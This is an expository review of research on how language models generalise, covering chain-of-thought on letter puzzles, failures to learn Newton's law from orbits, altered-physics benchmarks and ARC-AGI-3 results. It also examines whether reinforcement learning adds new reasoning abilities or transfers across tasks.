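Models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether this still helps on unfamiliar problems. They trained small models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters, so they knew everything the models had seen.

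The puzzles use two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns FISH into SVFU. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns FISH into ISHF. A typical puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

The models solved every puzzle that used a pair of operations from their training. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. Accuracy was 0.01%. The models always got the intermediate string right, but then continued as in the most similar pair from training, replacing each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. For FISH, they wrote ISHF and then VFUS, when the correct answer is SHFI. The rare correct answers were accidents that occurred with strings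 such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA, so the wrong operation gives the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, have this property, which fits the observed accuracy.

Models trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer but wrote the wrong intermediate string. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the models could get the right answer by copying the familiar steps. When the team introduced a third operation, for which order does matter, accuracy in this test fell to zero.

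Changes in length had a similar effect. Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 100% on strings of that length and 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. They tended to add or drop letters until there were four. Inserting a meaningless symbol into the question also lowered accuracy. Deleting or replacing a letter did too, but those failures are harder to interpret because the change can remove information the answer depends on.

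Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly a model can do:

average test loss ≤ average training loss + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/δ)/2*n*).

Loss measures how wrong an answer is and never exceeds *B*. There are *n* training examples, and δ is, as before, the chance that the bound fails. Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to the same set of puzzles. The test on the fourth pair shares no puzzles with the training data, so Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2*B*. This is more than the maximum loss, so the theorem allows every outcome from perfect answers to complete failure. Like the convex hull argument, the theorem measures the distance between the two sets of problems but doesn't account for any rule they share. The case against the models therefore rests on the experiments.

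The blogger Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters (adjustable weights) is too small to reason. He also argues that the puzzles require following a fixed procedure, whereas reasoning involves noticing a mistake and trying another approach, and that the study never compares models with people. The objection about size has become weaker because Zhao and colleagues also report similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the puzzles.

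A more serious weakness is the lack of variety in the training data. A model trained on only three pairs of operations can get a perfect training score by memorising three procedures, and one trained on only four-letter strings gets no information about other lengths. Learning the general rule would not improve either model's score. Models used in research train on text and code in which the same operations recur in a huge number of combinations, so their training favours learning the operations separately much more strongly. The failure on the missing pair also took very little new data to repair, with accuracy rising quickly once that pair made up about 0.015% of the data for further training. For unfamiliar strings, however, further training helped only when the new examples closely resembled the test strings.

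### Planetary orbits without the law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. It uses much more varied data, all generated by that law. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applied to new problems. The law gives the force between two bodies as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

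The researchers first simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, from solar systems with up to ten planets. They then trained a transformer, the same type of network as a language model, with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. It did very well on solar systems it had not seen. Its mean squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet had not moved.

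Vafa and colleagues then tested what the model had learned from orbits by training it on new tasks. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies, which they call the state, determine everything that happens next. They made 100 small datasets in which the value to predict was a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. If the model relied on the state, each copy should make similar predictions for two orbits in nearly the same state. Instead, the predictions often differed for orbits in similar states and were often similar for orbits in very different ones.

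Finally, the team trained the model further to predict force. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the model's predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. As a control, they used a very simple method that looks up the two most similar known states. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

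The comparison with the control is not quite fair, because the control was given the masses and the transformer was given only positions. A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. But the missing masses cannot fully explain the difference. In the test on our solar system, the team rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass no longer mattered. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions, and the resulting formula, *m*₁/*e*ʳ, was still wrong.

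Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the model received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any two words, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate 1/*r*². Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise during training, because otherwise small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off.

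These changes still did not produce Newton's law. The outcome depended on how many past positions the model could see. With 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With two, it was the other way round. The equations of motion explain why. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

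To predict the next position, a model given only the last two has to compute the acceleration, which depends on gravity, while a model given the last 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The ellipse-fitting model made better long-range predictions because noise affected it less. When a curve fits the data this well, training for accurate prediction doesn't push a model to learn the force law behind it.

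Liu and colleagues' result is also a limited rediscovery of Newton's law, because the restriction to two positions builds in part of the physics and the researchers had to know about force to look for it inside the network.

Vafa and colleagues saw the same kind of shortcut in the board game Othello. Models trained on move sequences almost always chose legal moves. But when these models were trained to draw the board, they often drew a wrong one that allowed the same moves as the real board. Such partial knowledge is still useful. A transformer first trained to predict moves learned to tell which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

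A model trained on general text, by contrast, has read about Newton's law. The team gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and the force at ten points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the remaining points were poor, although the law could be found from the data. In the published example, multiplying either of the first two known values by the squared distance from the sun gives the same result, about 0.0212. The experiment covered only five solar systems, but it suggests that these models could state a law and still fail to recognise it in unlabelled data.

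### Altered and disguised laws

A language model that produces Newton's law from orbital data may simply have remembered it. One way to avoid this problem is to change a familiar rule, as *Reasoning or Reciting?* did by setting sums in unusual bases. GPT-4 and other 2023 models did substantially worse on such counterfactual tasks than on the ordinary versions, even when a separate check showed that they had understood the new conditions, but they mostly stayed above chance. People would also make more mistakes in base nine, so the gap shows that the models rely on familiar cases, not that they lack the skill completely.

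Two later benchmarks apply this idea to scientific laws. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) has 239 tasks in which a system must find an equation that fits a table of numbers. In 111 of them, the answer is a known equation, rearranged. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), the designers pick one of the input variables, solve the equation for it, and write a new problem statement to match. For example, Newton's law of gravitation could become a formula for distance, *r* = √(*Gm*₁*m*₂/*F*). The other 128 tasks combine known scientific terms with invented but plausible ones.

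The best system in the original study reached 31%, but that was in April 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. The disguised equations are also a weaker test of discovery than the invented ones, because a model that recognises the physics can recall the usual formula and rearrange it without having to find a law in the data.

NewtonBench tests models on altered versions of standard physical laws. For example, a task might have gravity weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and the altered equations still have consistent units. The model chooses its own experiments and has to recover the hidden equation, which may be only one part of a larger system.

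What success on NewtonBench means depends on the data and the scoring. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) used measurements without noise and had a Gemini model judge whether a proposed law was equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. A correct answer therefore means finding the right form of an equation from perfect data. The paper also measured prediction errors on 5,000 other inputs. *Model Discovery Agent* bases its score entirely on forecasts for experiments the system has not seen. This is closer to what scientists want from a law, and a formula that merely fits the first measurements is more likely to fail.

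An altered law is often close to the original, and a model told to look for something odd may report an oddity where there is none. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) checks for the second problem. It puts the model in simulated rooms with movable objects, and 14 of the 15 basic scenes each change one physical law. The other scene has ordinary physics and a grey tile that does nothing, to test whether the model invents a special role for the tile.

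### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 simple computer games that come with no instructions, so the player doesn't know even the goal. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers built the games by hand from ideas that people grasp without schooling, such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and left out words, numbers and cultural symbols. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran up to a million random moves to make sure that nobody could pass any level after the first by luck.

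The score rewards efficiency as well as success. In the formula given in *Schema* (2026), each completed level earns the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions (with a small allowance for beating the human), weighted by the level's number. The weights in a six-level game add up to 21, so a model that completes only the first level, using three times as many actions as a person, scores (1/3)² × 1/21, or about 0.5%.

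In March 2026, people could solve every game, while all frontier models scored under 1%. A model can score this low and still make some progress, as the example shows. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often identified what an action did without working out the general rule. They also mistook new games for ones they already knew, as one would expect of a system that relies too heavily on its training data.

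A simpler cause of some of the low scores was that models lost their earlier reasoning during the test. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6, with the same weights, scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had passed the first.

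The largest jump came in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

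### Generalisation or practice?

A high score on unfamiliar games might come from practice on similar ones. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of its test, which used static puzzles. A developer can ask a model to write new puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, most of those in the test will resemble at least one that the model has trained on. As evidence, the foundation cites Gemini 3, which referred to the number code that ARC puzzles use for colours although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. Developers could create practice games for ARC-AGI-3 in the same way, starting from its 25 public games.

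Practice of this kind would not supply the answers to the other 110 games, which are not public. Each has its own rules, which a player has to discover while playing. ARC Prize observed Astra working out the mechanics of a new game, writing them down as logical rules in its own shorthand, and using them to plan its moves. A separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 provides similar evidence. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with an open-source system that can run offline.

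The most likely answer is both. Practice on generated games could teach a model to try each key, record what changes and test its guesses, and these habits would carry over to games with different rules. Working out new rules in a familiar format would still be generalisation, but the model would have been helped by practice. Researchers could measure how much practice matters by training two copies of an open model, one with generated games and one without, and comparing them on the private set.

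Either way, the results weaken a claim the foundation made in the spring. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on knowledge of the subject, and that models can automate work only where they have that knowledge and exact feedback on their answers. Astra worked out rules it could not have known in advance. But the games give clear feedback, since every action has an immediate, noise-free result and completing a level confirms that the player did something right.

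Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, was impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said he felt vindicated that an OpenAI product builds explicit symbolic models, an approach he had recommended for years. He thinks the main unknown is how robust the ability is, and expects it to work best where answers can be verified and to run into trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. The rules of these games are also much easier to find than most laws of nature, since people with no training can work out most of them in a few minutes using ideas they already have.

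## Does reinforcement learning give a model abilities its base model lacked?

Because RL trains a model on its own answers, it could in principle take the model far beyond its pretraining data. AlphaZero became stronger than any human at Go without studying human games. A major dispute in 2025 was whether language models gain anything comparable. Sceptics argued that RL only makes a model more reliable on problems its base model could already solve occasionally. Later evidence mostly supports them for ordinary training on mathematics problems. But RL has also taught models to combine skills in ways they previously could not, and in a few cases to solve problems they had always failed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models.

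### How rewards change a model

A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of right answers more probable and those of wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

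If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems. When a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 92% of its groups of eight contain no right answer. Only answers that the model samples can be rewarded, so when the chance is one in a million, it needs about 125,000 groups on average to produce one success.

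However, the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on easier problems can make the right answer to a hard one more likely, until that answer appears in a group of sampled answers and is rewarded. Much of the dispute is about how often this happens.

### More attempts at the same problem

To find out what a base model can already do, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

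pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A hypothetical base model solves each problem in a test with probability 0.01 per attempt. After RL, it solves 70% of the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 70% |
| 120 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 92% | 70% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is the better choice for a single attempt, but the base model is better with 256 attempts and a checker to pick out the right one.

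Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models, of 7 to 32 billion parameters, did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one experiment the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

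| Training steps | Right on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Overfitting may explain part of the later decline. Over the last 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose by about nine points on the training problems but by only one point on the new ones.

The two models also solved much the same problems. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, the base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Its answers were less varied, which only partly explains why it solved fewer problems. Yue and colleagues made its sampling more random to match the base model's variety, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts.

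Unlike the RL-trained models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, on worked answers from a stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. A network of this size could therefore learn to solve more problems, but RL did not produce that improvement.

### The reweighting argument

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give a formal version of the sceptical view. They consider an idealised form of RL that balances higher rewards against staying close to the base model. The best solution is

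new probability of an answer = old probability × *e*^(β*R*) / *Z*,

where *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, β measures how strongly training favours reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by *e*^β. If that factor is 100, a 1% chance becomes about 50%, but a chance of one in a billion only becomes one in ten million. A chance of zero stays at zero.

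Correct answers also keep their relative frequencies after training. If the base model reaches correct answers by a standard method 999 times as often as by an unusual one, so does the trained model. For someone hoping for a new idea, this is more discouraging than the limit at zero.

The limit at zero probability matters little by itself because, as Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every possible text some positive probability. The practical question is whether right answers are too rare to turn up during training.

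The formula also cannot explain why trained models fail on some problems that their base models could solve. Wu and colleagues prove that increasing the odds of right answers can only raise pass@k. The losses must therefore come from ways in which real training differs from the ideal, such as learning from a few samples and using the same weights for all problems. This suggests that better methods could avoid the losses.

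The team measured gains and losses by comparing several models before and after RL. They tested every model on mathematics, and all but the smallest on science, programming and factual questions as well. A problem counted as "gained" if the starting model missed it in every attempt and the trained model solved it at least once, and as "lost" if the reverse was true.

| Trained model | Parameters | Kept | Gained | Lost |
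|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses outnumbered gains in every comparison, even though each model had between 256 and 8,192 attempts per problem. Some gains and losses are due to luck, since a model can easily miss a problem that it solves once in several thousand attempts. Even two identical models would show some of each, in roughly equal numbers. Chance cannot plausibly explain ProRL's 163 losses against 36 gains, but it could explain 23 losses against 16 gains.

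### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times for each answer.

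By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model on AIME problems at up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training. On easier tests the two were close because the base model soon found sound solutions too. Training did not improve performance on a test with many physics questions and free-form answers, possibly because the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

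Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that a fifth of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%. The average reward, at 1 per right answer, is then 0.26. Correct reasoning averages 0.64 above that and flawed reasoning 0.16 below, so training favours correct reasoning without checking it. This argument is compatible with the sceptics' position, since correct reasoning has to appear before training can favour it.

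Lucky guesses explain only part of the crossing. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school mathematics questions, and on five of six from AIME. They also found the crossing in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Base models do produce sound solutions to these problems, though rarely, and tests that check only the final answer overstate how many.

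### Longer training on more kinds of task

ProRL, a 2025 paper, argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon and covered too few subjects, mainly mathematics. It reported that a model trained for longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles, could solve problems its starting model could not.

Wu and colleagues retested ProRL on the puzzles and first corrected for answer format. The starting model often wrote right answers in a form that the marking program rejected, so some of the apparent gain was only better formatting. After the correction, the results varied by puzzle:

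| Puzzle | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network of 20 points | 0% at 1 attempt, 90% at 4,096 | 88% at 1 attempt, 100% at 8 |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2% at 1 attempt, 35% at 16,384 | 10% at 1 attempt, 49% at 16,384 |
| Family relationships | 14% at 1 attempt, 100% at 1,024 | 84% at 1 attempt, 88% at 1,024 |

ProRL stayed ahead of its base model to the end of a very long test on Boxnet, which is evidence that reinforcement learning gave it new abilities. On problems about family relationships, it became reliable on most but could no longer solve the rest.

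The colouring puzzle shows how hard it is to separate reliability from ability. The starting model could solve it, but so rarely that few users would ever have seen a solution. Suppose a model chooses each of the 20 colours correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. It gets the whole network right 0.08% of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.994, that figure rises to 89%. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which RL makes partly reliable skills work together. A long proof or research project has far more than 20 steps, so a model that became more reliable at familiar steps could produce new results even if it learned no new kind of step.

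### Problems the model had never solved

Other researchers designed tasks that the starting model fails however often it tries. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of programming problems called DELTA. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape, and the factory has two kinds of machine, one that removes a colour from the front and one that adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so neither the language nor the puzzles could have been in the training data.

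In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Given 12,800 failures in a row, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below about one in 4,000, though no finite test can show that it was exactly zero. When the team trained the model with a reward only for programs that passed every test case, it made no progress, as the GRPO formula predicts.

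The team then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with almost no programs fully correct. But when the team switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model now had occasional successes to learn from. For around 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed. Then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%, on the test puzzles as well.

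This is the best evidence against a strict reading of the sceptical view, although it is less clear how new the learned method was. Finding a pattern in a string is a standard exercise in computer science, so the model may have learned to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar language. Sun and colleagues argue, however, that the restricted set of machines requires different strategies from ordinary programming.

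Even with partial credit, the model never wrote a fully correct program for a harder family of puzzles. Practice on easier puzzles could substitute for partial credit, but only if they were related to the target. The model went on to master the original family after training on puzzles about other tape patterns, but not after training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers.

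A few worked solutions can also get training started. Cai and colleagues gave 7- and 8-billion-parameter models 256 attempts at each training problem and chose 20 problems near the edge of what each model could solve. A stronger model wrote solutions to them, and the smaller models were trained on these before RL. After three rounds, the share of test problems they solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training. Ordinary RL lowered that share by 0.5 points. Part of the gain may come from the stronger model, since distillation also raises pass@k without RL. No stronger model has the solution to an open research problem, so it couldn't supply one for training.

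### Combining known skills

Several experiments distinguish the skills a model already has from its ability to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model to apply individual functions to strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another repeat its first letter, so applying them in that order to ABC would give CCBA. They then used RL to train the model on problems that required two functions in a row.

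The model learned to apply pairs of functions it had not practised, as well as longer chains. The skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's individual operations. Training the model by imitation on the same data produced none of these results. This may help explain why the models of Zhao and colleagues, which also learned by imitation, failed on letter puzzles. However, the reward has to depend on combining functions. In a shorter account of the work, Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

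*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. In its experiments, training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but the results suggest that training on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When the model had first seen worked examples with two parts, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. The GRPO formula suggests one reason why this differs from Yuan's result. RL in *Select and Improve* used chains of at least three parts. A model with no practice in combining parts may almost never solve these,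 so it may have received too few rewards to learn from.

The ICML paper *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* offers especially clean evidence because the whole pretraining distribution was known. The study trained a model on simple rules for replacing symbols, then rewarded only correct final answers. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off, so RL did more than repeat the model's early successes.

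Some combinations are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could solve problems with more numbers than those in training and handle expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak when the nesting was on the right, as in 2 × (3 + (5 × 7)).

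Pretraining also limits what RL can build on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled all three stages of training. A model could apply its reasoning in a rare setting only if its pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. Adding a mid-training stage between pretraining and RL improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% over RL alone, with the same amount of computation.

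### Harder problems and new strategies

DELTA also tests the three kinds of generalisation from OMEGA, an earlier paper by the same lead author, which based them on Boden's scale. The model writes programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. It was trained on six basic types of simulation and then tested on harder versions, combinations, and cases with qualitatively different motion.

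The model solved 70% to 85% of the basic problems, 50% to 75% of slightly harder versions, and less than 10% of the hardest. Its success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70% on combinations it had not practised, such as a container that both rotates and moves, but stayed near zero on cases meant to require a new approach, such as a ball whose path repeats perfectly.

The strong result on combinations differs from OMEGA's, where RL often raised accuracy above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but rarely taught the model to use both in one solution. Sun and colleagues found that combining skills worked only when the two were conceptually close and training had reinforced both. DELTA suggests that programs are easier to combine because a model can put one piece of code next to another, whereas a mathematical solution may need a new idea to connect its parts.

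Both studies found almost no new strategies, but neither rewarded the model for finding one. In each, the model trained on problems that familiar methods could solve and was then tested on problems that they could not. The Manufactoria model, by contrast, practised the type of puzzle it had failed and received partial credit along the way. The two studies are therefore evidence against expecting new strategies to emerge as a by-product of training on routine problems. They are much weaker evidence about RL aimed directly at an unsolved problem, where the model would be rewarded for finding a new strategy.

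### Larger models

The RL experiments described here used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and many used far smaller ones. Companies rarely publish the size of their frontier models or release the base versions, so outsiders cannot run the same comparisons on the systems behind the discoveries of 2026.

There are some signs that larger models lose less ability during RL. In the counts by Wu and colleagues, ProRL failed on about 6% of the problems its starting model could solve, while each of the 14-billion-parameter models failed on only about 1%. These models also differed in their training data and methods, and the larger ones had fewer attempts, so size may not be the cause.

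The benefit of practice in combining shows no sign of disappearing as models grow. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. It then tested models on chains of three, and compared them with models that had trained on ordinary problems:

| Parameters | RL on ordinary problems | RL on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
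| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These are success rates averaged over eight attempts, so they measure reliability, and we can't tell from them whether some of the chains had been impossible for the model before reinforcement learning.

RL should also achieve more with a stronger base model. A small model might solve a problem once in a billion attempts and a large model once in a hundred, which is often enough for ordinary RL to reward. In tests by Sun and colleagues in 2025, GPT-5 solved some medium-difficulty Manufactoria puzzles on which the other models scored close to zero, although it too failed on the hardest. To measure how much RL adds to what the base model can do, researchers would need to train base models of several sizes on the same known data and apply the same RL to each.

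## Does reinforcement learning on one kind of task improve others?

Reinforcement learning on one subject often raises a small model's scores in others. Training on mathematics has raised programming scores, and training on poker has raised mathematics scores. But training on ordinary conversation brings similar gains, and some models improve even when the rewards are random. Much of the apparent transfer therefore seems to come from getting the model to use what it learned in pretraining, or from teaching it the expected answer format. Models that already follow instructions well gain much less.

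### How researchers measure transfer

To measure transfer, researchers train a model on one kind of task and test it on other kinds before and after. If accuracy on programming problems rises from 60% to 70% after training on mathematics, the transfer is +10 percentage points. Working out what caused the change is harder.

Apparent gains often come from fixing the answer format, as with ProRL's puzzle scores. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter base model often wrote the symbol for a line break in its programs instead of an actual line break, so the code would not run. Correcting the line breaks raised its score on a set of basic programming problems from 9.8% to 43.1%. Without that correction, any training that fixed the error would have seemed to teach programming.

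The wording around a question can matter just as much. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) took a model already tuned to follow instructions and trained it on logic puzzles. It then solved 73.2% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with the prompt wording used in training, but only 1.8% with another standard wording. A weak prompt can also make the starting model look worse than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

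Researchers also need to control for answer length, because a test may cut off a long answer before it ends, and a judge may prefer long answers just because they are long. To check whether the model has lost other abilities, researchers include tasks unlike those it was trained on, such as following detailed instructions. Chance can also shift scores noticeably on small tests. For example, one more correct answer on a year's AIME adds 3.3 percentage points.

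### Gains from random rewards

The best-known false positive comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

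If random rewards can raise a model's mathematics scores, a rise after training on poker, for example, does not show that the model learned any mathematics from poker. Showing that requires a larger gain than uninformative training produces in the same model.

One explanation is that GRPO restricts increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones. It stops adjusting a token's probability once that probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.9 can't reach it by rising, because a 20% increase would take it above 1. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards carry no information.

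In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency was to reason in Python code without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%, for an overall score of about 49%. If the share of answers with code had risen to 90% and the accuracy of each kind had stayed the same, the score would have been 57.6%. So the change of style accounts for about 8 points of the 21-point gain, and even a share of 100% would account for only 11 or 12.

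Memorised answers may explain some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the same model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the training switches the model to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found steady improvement only with correct rewards when it used newly generated calculations, which could not have leaked into the training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts less weight on contamination and argues that such training mainly changes how varied the model's choices are.

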